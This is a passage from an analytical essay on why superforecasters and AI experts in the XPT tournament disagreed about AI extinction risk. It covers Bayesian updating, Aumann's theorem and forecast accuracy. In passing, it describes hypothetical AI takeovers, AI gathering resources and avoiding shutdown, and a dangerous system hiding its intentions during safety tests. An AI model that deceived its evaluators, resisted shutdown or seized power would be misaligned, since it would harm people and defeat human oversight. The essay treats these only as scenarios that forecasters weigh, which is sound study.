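The two sides also disagreed about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group put the chance at 43%, and the sceptics put it at 2%. People within the same group also disagreed about how such growth would affect safety. Ten of the 22 thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no effect. Some reasoned that only a very powerful and dangerous AI could produce such growth,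 and others reasoned that if an AI was making people so rich, they must have learned to control it.

### Takeovers that the definition left out

Ryan, who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, thought the definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. In one of his examples, AI systems kill hundreds of millions of people while seizing power and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, they win legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually acquire nearly all wealth and power. In both cases the economy would grow and millions of people would survive, so neither would meet the definition.

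FRI answered that it had tried to write a broader definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. FRI had also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so the groups' disagreement is not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

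This is a good answer for takeovers with mass deaths but not for peaceful ones. The question about displacement comes closer to covering peaceful takeovers, but it also includes futures that people might welcome, such as one in which they willingly rely on honest AI advisers. A better definition would probably raise the concerned group's estimate. It might also raise the sceptics' estimate, since they expected AI to gain great power eventually, but their date of 2450 suggests that most of them would still give a low figure for this century.

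### Slow change and more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that many of these disputes came from more general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, new technologies take a long time to spread, and people respond to threats. The concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

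Both groups also argued from the rule that a long series of specific events is unlikely, but they reached opposite conclusions. The sceptics said that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants said that many things must go right for it to survive. Suppose that four independent conditions each have a 60% chance. If extinction requires all four, its probability is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If survival requires all four, the probability of extinction is 87%. A better estimate of any one condition would not settle which calculation is appropriate.

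The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants would rely on multi-step theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Many sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see evidence of it in practice. Blake told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except perhaps in fields like mathematics. If experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

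A difference in worldview would explain why people who could summarise each other's arguments were not persuaded by them, and why those who feared AI in the XPT also tended to fear nuclear war and pandemics. But FRI inferred this difference from what participants wrote and said about AI, without measuring anyone's worldview, and a person who disagrees with someone about AI will naturally also distrust their way of thinking about it.

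One commenter therefore wanted to know whether the concerned participants also relied on long theoretical arguments in other subjects. If they did so only for AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another offered a more innocent explanation, that people's style of argument results from the position they are defending. Nobody has built an AI more capable than people, so a sceptic can point to the past. Someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes a theory with several steps.

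This seems at least partly right, and it weakens the case for a general difference in worldview, but it doesn't make the concerned position more likely to be true. As a third commenter replied, long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The contrast between theory and precedent is also less sharp than it seems, because the fate of less intelligent species is itself a precedent. That precedent is imperfect because mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them, whereas people do design AI.

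Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence from outside the field of forecasting. They used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into types such as facts, forecasts, causes and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but they disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures.

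Across all topics, arguments for pessimistic conclusions used an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. This fits the idea that worried people make longer arguments, but the difference is small. Within a given topic, the two sides used a similar mix of premises, which counts against a deep divide over what kind of evidence is acceptable, at least among podcast guests. These guests are not superforecasters and may choose their arguments to suit an audience.

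### How often adversaries change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 other adversarial collaborations, most of them in the social sciences. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, and 24% reported no change. Another 41% gave complicated answers, for instance that each side had learned when its own theory applied. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their beliefs enough.

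These figures probably overstate how well the method works. All 29 scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and they were describing their own open-mindedness. FRI used a better test, recording its participants' estimates before and after the study. Of the 22 participants, 15 changed their estimate for a reason other than a typing error, about twice the share in the survey. Yet the two groups remained almost 20 points apart, so the number of people who change their minds is a poor measure of how much closer they come to agreement.

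The scholars could also design an experiment together and see the result. Even then, one person who had refereed several of these projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely. The results usually showed that both sides had been exaggerating. FRI's participants could not run an experiment to test what would happen by 2100. Their nearest equivalent was the question about dangerous abilities, which might not be answered until the end of 2030.

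## Whether rational people should have converged

Neither the XPT nor the 2023 follow-up brought the two sides together. In their 2025 journal paper on the XPT, Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling in "Bayesian agents methodically sifting through elusive clues about distant futures", meaning people who revise their probabilities exactly as probability theory requires. They argue that it is less puzzling in people with limited powers of reasoning who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when they face no prospect of an embarrassing score soon.

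### What shared evidence does to a disagreement

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the danger is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. The superforecasters' final median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or odds of 0.0038. The AI experts' was 3%, or odds of 0.031. Suppose both groups learn of a finding and agree that it is five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Both multiply their odds by five, which raises the superforecasters' probability to about 1.9% and the experts' to 13.4%. The table extends the example to more independent findings of the same strength.

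| Findings | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 13.4% | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 43.6% | 35 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 32.3% | 79.4% | 47 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 70.4% | 95.1% | 25 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 92.3% | 99.0% | 7 | 8.1 |

The two groups interpret every finding identically, yet the first three findings move them further apart in percentage points. The gap closes only once the evidence is strong enough to make both nearly certain. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarises their result. Two Bayesians who see the same endless stream of evidence will come to agree about the future, as long as neither began by ruling out something that the other thought possible. The XPT's participants had four months, and nothing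 they could show one another about the year 2100 was nearly as decisive as five such findings.

Discussion has a very different effect when people disagree because they have seen different evidence. Suppose that an expert and a superforecaster both started with odds of 1 in 100. The expert then saw evidence that multiplied her odds by 3.1, and the superforecaster saw unrelated evidence that multiplied his by 0.38. They would now give probabilities of 3% and 0.38%, as before. But if they described their evidence to each other in a single conversation, both would apply both factors and agree on 1.2%.

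Talking can therefore remove the part of a disagreement that comes from private information, but not the part that comes from different starting points. If the XPT's teams shared most of what they knew, their remaining disagreement came mainly from different starting points.

By this measure, the groups moved somewhat closer. In the first stage, the median forecast for AI extinction was 6% among experts and 0.5% among superforecasters, so the experts' odds were 12.7 times the superforecasters'. By the end, the ratio was 8.1. If everyone had only received the same new evidence and interpreted it the same way, the ratio would have stayed at 12.7. Some private information may have reached the experts, though Karger's doubts about whether their change was statistically significant apply here too.

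People can also disagree about what a finding means. An AI company might test a new system and report no dangerous behaviour. A superforecaster who trusts the test, and thinks this result twice as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, would lower their forecast from 0.38% to 0.19%. An expert who suspects that a dangerous system would hide its intentions, and so thinks the result equally likely either way, would stay at 3%. The ratio of their odds would double to 16, even though both had applied Bayes' rule correctly.

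In Freeborn and colleagues' models, people hold many connected beliefs, including about which sources are reliable, and the same evidence can push them in opposite directions on a question. The paper's real-world example is the 2018 Senate testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court nominee she accused of assault. Beforehand, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days after watching the same hearing, 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The polls can't show whether these people reasoned well from different assumptions or just sided with their party, and the XPT's medians leave the same ambiguity.

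### Aumann's theorem

The best-known reason to expect agreement is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. A person's prior probabilities are the ones she would assign before receiving any of the information that distinguishes her from the other person. "Common knowledge" means that both people know each other's current probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

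To prove this, let P be the smallest set of possible situations that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's information divides P into smaller sets. She would give the event the same probability, q₁, in every one of them, since otherwise her number would not be common knowledge. Her prior probability for the event given P is an average of these identical numbers, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning gives q₂ for the second person. Since they share a prior and both numbers are the probability of the same event given P, q₁ = q₂.

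Merely knowing each other's numbers is not enough, as one of Aumann's examples shows. Four cases, W, X, Y and Z, are equally likely, and the event happens in W and Z. Ruth can tell only whether the truth lies in the pair W and X or the pair Y and Z. Sam can tell only whether or not it is Z. In fact the truth is W, so Ruth gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Sam gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, and they disagree. If they speak in turn, however, the disagreement ends:

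1. Ruth says 1/2. Sam learns nothing, because she would have said this in any of the four cases.
2. Sam says 1/3, which reveals that the truth is not Z. Ruth already knew that.
3. Ruth says 1/2 again. If she had been choosing between Y and Z, Sam's answer would have left her with only Y, and she would have dropped to zero. Sam can therefore rule out Y.
4. Sam is left with W and X, and moves to 1/2.

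Sam changes his mind because Ruth did not change hers. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and can distinguish only a finite number of situations. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers until the last round and then agree. So two forecasters who had not changed their estimates by October 2022 could in principle have been close to agreeing.

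Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such cases to be rare, so that is not a likely account of the XPT. In nearly all the situations their model allows, the pair needs only one step to reach the probability they would have reached by pooling all their information. But their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), shows that any finite conversation, "no matter how crazy it sounds", is a rational dialogue in some context. Four months of disagreement therefore can't by itself prove that anybody reasoned badly. To judge the participants' reasoning, we also need to know which of the theorem's conditions they met.

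### The conditions the tournament did not meet

The common prior is the hardest condition to defend. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, and remarked that his own theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also consider the assumption of identical priors problematic in practical disputes, and observe that people often still disagree after thorough briefing and joint deliberation.

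For AI extinction, it is unclear what the shared prior would be. Humanity's long survival and the fate of less intelligent species suggest starting points that differ by far more than a factor of eight, and people have no body of data for choosing between them. Aumann made a related point about the Delphi method. He thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if they have "innate" differences in their priors.

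Participants' forecasts were not common knowledge either. The website sometimes hid them, and participants who misjudged one another's forecasts can't have known what the others thought, which is the least that common knowledge requires.

Agreement also requires each person to trust the other's reasoning. In the third step of the example, Sam learns something only because he is sure that Ruth would have moved if her information had been different. If he thinks she is stubborn, he learns nothing from her second "1/2". Participants on both sides doubted each other's judgement, and anyone with such doubts would learn very little from the other side's refusal to move. Aumann recognised this difficulty, writing that people who respect each other's acumen may still attribute systematic biases to each other. He credited the psychologist Amos Tversky with suggesting that people disregard information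 that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four further assumptions that Aumann's proof needs but his statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each of them revises by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that nobody has revised their beliefs on the basis of a falsehood. Lederman constructs examples showing that relaxing any one of these assumptions lets people with the same prior openly disagree. XPT participants could hardly take these assumptions for granted about one another, as some had seen careless answers from their teammates.

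A bare probability also conceals how much evidence lies behind it. Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who has seen one toss land heads and someone who has seen three heads in four tosses can both put the chance of heads at 2/3. A listener who has seen different tosses should revise their own estimate more after hearing from the second person, but can't tell from the number alone which person gave it. Likewise, an estimate of 3% for AI extinction might come from ten years of research or from an afternoon spent on Joseph Carlsmith's six steps.

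A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a case where two people may have seen the same evidence. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and Abigail and Benjamin don't know which side. It is tossed twice, and each of them sees one toss, possibly the same one. Both see heads, so each thinks it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her estimate, Benjamin should raise his only to 94%. He should raise it to 99% if he knows they saw different tosses, and stay at 90% if he knows they saw the same one. Similarly, several AI experts who independently report 3% may have read the same two books.

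The reviewer concludes that ordinary people reach agreement mainly by sharing their observations, because they can't reconstruct someone's evidence from a number. The XPT's teams shared reasons as well as numbers, which makes some of the failed conditions less important. Two people who have shared all their evidence don't need an infinite chain of knowledge about each other's forecasts, but they still need a common prior and a common view of what the evidence means, the conditions the participants were furthest from meeting.

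### The evidence for confirmation-seeking

Karger and colleagues support their explanation with two findings. Strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The idea behind the first finding is that forecasters who expect to be scored within two years have a reason to look for evidence against their views. Nobody will confront them with the outcome of a forecast for 2100, so they can go on believing what they prefer.

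Several beliefs would produce the same pattern without any ulterior motive. A person who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans, perhaps in the 2040s, should forecast nothing unusual for 2024 but serious danger by 2100. Small differences in expected growth rates also compound. If one forecaster expects some quantity to grow by 20% a year from 2022 and another expects 30%, their forecasts differ by only 17% in 2024 but by a factor of more than 500 in 2100.

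Karger and colleagues would have stronger evidence if they varied the feedback while keeping the date in the question fixed. For example, organisers could tell a random half of the participants that a panel would publicly criticise their reasoning about 2100 within a month. If fear of embarrassment restrains people, that half should give less extreme forecasts. In the XPT, questions about the distant future were both more uncertain and less likely to embarrass forecasters, so the two explanations predict the same result.

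Extinction by 2030 comes closest to being an exception, but it fits the theory poorly. The date was close, yet the AI experts' median of 0.02% was 200 times the superforecasters'. This may be because a forecast that low looks reasonable if nothing happens, but so does a sceptic's forecast of one in a million. If so, a near deadline does little to discipline either side's forecasts of very unlikely events.

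The overestimates of other people's views also have an ordinary explanation. Someone who has studied an argument and found it convincing will naturally expect others who read it to be convinced. If everyone assumed that others shared their opinion, the worried participants would overestimate the typical forecast and the sceptics would underestimate it. But because superforecasters were the majority, a typical sceptic who did this would land close to the median of all participants without understanding anyone else's views. The worried minority would then seem biased and the sceptics would seem to have good judgement, even though both groups had made the same assumption.

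Both findings concern the worried side, but the proposed mechanism applies to everyone. If anything, a low forecast for extinction is safer from embarrassment than a high one, because nobody would be alive to criticise it if it proved wrong. The way the medians moved also counts slightly against the sceptics, because people who look only for confirmation should hold or harden their position, and that describes the superforecasters better than the experts.

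Readers argued about the same problem in the forum thread *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. One wrote that AI safety researchers owe their jobs and status to the belief that the risk is high. Another replied that AI developers profit from the belief that it is low, so the argument can be made in either direction and explains little without further evidence. A third said that selection could also work in both directions, since people who doubt the danger may never go into AI safety, and skilled forecasters who come to fear it may leave forecasting to work on it.

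Confirmation-seeking probably contributed to the result, since psychologists find it in almost every setting they study. But the two findings don't distinguish its effect from that of sincere disagreement about the long run, and they don't suggest that the worried participants were more prone to it than the sceptics.

### Debaters who persuaded themselves

Researchers can assign people a position to test more directly whether arguing for it makes them believe it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assigned teams to support or oppose motions, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The two sides should therefore have held the same beliefs on average, apart from any effect of the assignment.

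After preparing but before debating, the debaters estimated the probability that certain relevant factual statements were true. The two sides' estimates differed by 7 percentage points, with each side giving higher probabilities to statements that helped its case. The sides also differed by 6 points on whether the motion's supporters would win most of the debates in other rooms, an outcome that did not depend on their own skill.

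An hour of debate barely changed this. The gap on facts fell from 7 points to 5 and the gap on other rooms' debates widened by about 1 point, but neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had evidently been listening, because they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side, up from 2.8. The gap on facts associated with leaning politically left or right shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. Nobody had been rewarded for defending their own political views, and many debaters had argued against those views. Schwardmann and colleagues infer that disagreement may persist when people have to keep defending their positions.

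Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't correct for their one-sided search. The researchers estimate that this accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Veteran debaters were about half as biased about facts as novices, but just as biased about which side would win elsewhere. Judges at the online competitions predicted the bias quite accurately, so debaters were biased even though their community knew about the problem.

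The XPT's persuasion rewards put participants in a similar position to the debaters, except that participants defended views they already held, and did so for months instead of an hour. But the effect in the debates is small compared with the XPT's gap on AI. A 7-point difference near the middle of the scale, such as 53.5% against 46.5%, is an odds ratio of 1.3, while the odds ratio between the XPT's groups was 8.1 at the end. Self-persuasion would have to be much stronger among people with long-held views to explain most of that gap.

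### Whether larger prizes would have helped

At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize for an accurate answer at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize did not reduce bias about facts. It reduced bias about the other debates by 4 points out of 9, but a difference that size could easily be chance. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for facts runs from a 70% reduction in bias to an increase of nearly 90%. The study shows that self-persuasion can persist despite a tenfold rise in the reward for accuracy, but it doesn't rule out an effect of money. Being biased also cost very little, about 0.19 euros on average with the small prize and 2 euros with the large one.

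The XPT's organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100 in time, so they could have increased only the rewards for near-term accuracy, predicting other participants' forecasts, and persuasion. Bigger rewards for near-term accuracy would have applied to questions on which the two sides already agreed. Bigger rewards for persuasion would have given people more reason to build a one-sided case, which is how the debaters came to believe theirs. Bigger rewards for predicting opponents' forecasts look more promising because they encourage people to learn how the other side thinks, but a participant can predict an opponent's forecast perfectly and still think it is wrong.

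Schwardmann and colleagues caution that debating contests are extremely competitive, and that people who are trying to reach a consensus may respond differently. Freeborn and colleagues offer some evidence from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who alters it. Across 3,051 posts, replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn the badge. Replies that attacked the poster's assumptions were less likely to earn it, as were replies that relied on logic and evidence, though by a smaller margin. The posters' openness may partly explain the concessions, because it is easier to concede points to someone who is already wavering. Still, the results suggest that the organisers might have gained more by rewarding participants for admitting weaknesses in their own case than by raising the existing prizes.

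### Whether each side should have deferred to the other

A participant could also treat the other group's estimate as evidence, whatever she thought of the group's arguments. In a paper quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that under Aumann's assumptions, another person's opinion is a "powerful summary of everything that person knows". A superforecaster who had never worked on machine learning might reasonably think that specialists were worried because of something he had not seen.

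Philosophers disagree about how much two equally capable and equally well-informed people should change their views when they find that they disagree. Freeborn and colleagues describe two camps. "Conciliationists" hold that both people should change their confidence substantially, and Adam Elga argues that each should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. Giving the final medians equal weight produces 1.7% if one averages the probabilities and 1.1% if one takes the geometric mean of the odds. "Steadfast" philosophers such as Thomas Kelly reply that people must weigh all their evidence, including their original reasons. If a participant has already examined the evidence behind her opponent's opinion, giving weight to the opinion as well may count that evidence twice.

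Kelly's objection grew stronger as the XPT went on. When the groups first met, the other side's forecasts reflected a lot of material that a participant had not read. After months of discussion, a diligent participant had seen much of it. But the forecasts still gave her some evidence about her own reliability. If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, each has reason to check their work, even though both can see every figure.

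All of this assumes the two groups were roughly equal judges of the question. Superforecasters had the better record, but a commenter in the *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* thread argued that the main study behind their supposed superiority to experts was unfair because it compared forecasts combined by a purpose-built algorithm with prices from a thinly traded market. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, which leaves neither side with a clear claim to authority. Participants in the thread also pointed out that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, gave much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe, so anyone who defers to good forecasters still has to choose which ones.

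Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of deference altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask readers to imagine the two of them predicting an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Any sensible person would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. This rule is sound when there is no reason to think the speaker knows the subject, but it is less persuasive against AI specialists, who know a good deal about AI even if nobody has shown that they can forecast its effects on society.

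The better reason to discount the other side's opinion is that it was predictable. If an AI specialist who volunteers for a tournament on extinction would probably be worried whether or not the danger was real, then her worry has a likelihood ratio close to one and should hardly change anyone's odds. The same applies to a superforecaster who would have given a low probability to almost any unprecedented disaster. Each group had some grounds for suspecting this of the other, but both included people who did not fit the stereotype, so the suspicion justifies giving the other side's opinion a small weight rather than none.

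Giving even a small weight to the other group's forecasts would have visibly narrowed the gap. If each group had moved a quarter of the way towards the other in log odds after the first stage, the experts would have gone from 6% to 3.3%, the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.9%, and the ratio of their odds from 12.7 to 3.6. The experts finished at 3%, close to that hypothetical figure, though they may have moved for other reasons. The superforecasters finished at 0.38%, less than half of theirs.

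## What the questions resolved by 2025 show

Many of the tournament's forecasts were about things due within a few years, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could later compare the groups' accuracy. This offered one way to choose between them without weighing their credentials. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. It puts the total number of XPT questions at 172, apparently because it counts each date or quantity within the original 59 separately.

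### Accuracy on all 38 questions

FRI compared accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation above average is more accurate than about 84% of the others.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

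However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of always predicting no change or always predicting that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts continuity will do well on such questions until something dramatic happens. The 38 questions are therefore a poor test of the experts' complaint that superforecasters underrate dangers with no precedent.

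Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The reason is easiest to see with averages. If fᵢ is each person's forecast, f̄ is the average forecast and y is the outcome, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

If three people give an event chances of 10%, 20% and 60% and it doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.137, but their average forecast of 30% has a squared error of only 0.09. The more the forecasters differ, the more they gain by combining their answers. But there was only weak evidence that the XPT's medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts also can't remove an error that everyone shares, and on AI most participants erred in the same direction.

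### Too little progress in AI, too much in climate technology

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

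| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four, but they gave none of these outcomes more than a 50% chance. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late.

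Test scores are only one measure of AI progress. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and the number of research papers. The XPT's four results may therefore exaggerate how far its participants underestimated AI in general.

Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

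In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate specialists less accurate. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will improve, and AI happened to improve extraordinarily quickly. Two climate questions can't establish such a tendency, but they are a reason not to conclude from the AI results that specialists in general deserve more trust.

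### What the four AI results are worth

The ratios in the table measure how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, an observer could multiply them:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

On this calculation, the experts gave the whole set of outcomes a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters gave it about 1 in 32,000. That ratio, about 65 to 1, would be very strong evidence in the experts' favor.

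The multiplication is valid only if learning one result would not have changed anyone's forecast of the others. But the same general advances in language models helped with all four tests. A superforecaster who saw models do unexpectedly well on MATH in 2023 would have had good reason to raise their forecast for the Olympiad.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI progress is either fast or slow, and that each of the four results has a 60% chance if it is fast and no chance if it is slow. To arrive at the superforecasters' average of 9.7%, someone must give fast progress a probability of about 16%. To arrive at the experts' 24.6%, they must give it 41%. The chance of all four results is then

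- for the superforecasters, 0.16 × 0.6⁴, or about 2.1%
- for the experts, 0.41 × 0.6⁴, or about 5.3%

The ratio is only 2.5 to 1. Together, the results show that progress was fast, as any one of them would alone.

If instead any system good enough for Olympiad gold would also have achieved the other three scores, the chance of all four is just the chance of the gold medal, and the evidence favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. The real figure must lie between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1. It is probably much closer to the low end, since two of the tests were in mathematics and similar systems excelled at all four.

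The implications for extinction are harder still to judge. An observer who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 and averaged their forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, would have got 1.7%. Shifting her trust towards the experts by 3.7 to 1 would give them 79% of the weight and raise her estimate to 2.4%. A shift of 65 to 1 would give them 98.5% of the weight and raise it to almost 3%.

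Both calculations depend on the assumption that people who are right about test scores are also more likely to be right about whether AI will kill everyone. The four results don't test that assumption. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score perfectly and still be wrong about whether developers can control the systems that achieve them. In the survey after the tournament, even assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. A superforecaster who fully accepted the experts' view of timing would therefore have had reason to raise their estimate several times over, but not to match the experts'.

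### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was related to their estimates of risk. It sorted them into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. People who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts had tended to give lower estimates of risk, but people who were good at predicting events did not tend to give higher or lower ones.

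The participants' track records don't settle the dispute. They don't show that superforecasters forecast better than specialists in the specialists' own fields, or that worried participants forecast better than others, even though the AI experts beat the superforecasters on AI.

It is weaker evidence that no connection exists. A score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which hides real relationships. The standard formula is

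observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not due to chance. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3, and the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8. The expected correlation is then only about 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, a study would have only about an even chance of finding a correlation that small to be statistically significant. Overall scores may also hide opposite patterns in different subjects, since expecting rapid change improved a forecaster's score on AI and worsened it on climate technology.

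More resolved questions would reduce the noise. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. A longer record of predicting benchmarks may not resolve this disagreement.

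Extinction can never provide the missing track record. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees some promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and might use to learn something about larger ones. How much they could learn would depend on the cause. A costly software failure in a power grid would show that people had trusted AI too much, but it would provide little evidence about whether an AI would resist being switched off.

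### AI progress by December 2026

The XPT's longer-range forecasts of AI also look slow by later standards. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' medians as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100. On a separate question about the first publicly known "advanced AI", the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, though only nine of the experts answered.

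The best evidence of how opinion has changed since then comes from a panel that FRI began surveying in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, FRI asked them whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, when. FRI defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the useful mental work in every mainly non-physical occupation.

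According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance of being developed. Assuming it is, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Together, the superforecasters' medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice the chance the XPT's superforecasters gave of Bostrom announcing AGI by 2050. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different members and defined AGI differently. But in 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did, and by 2026 they no longer did.

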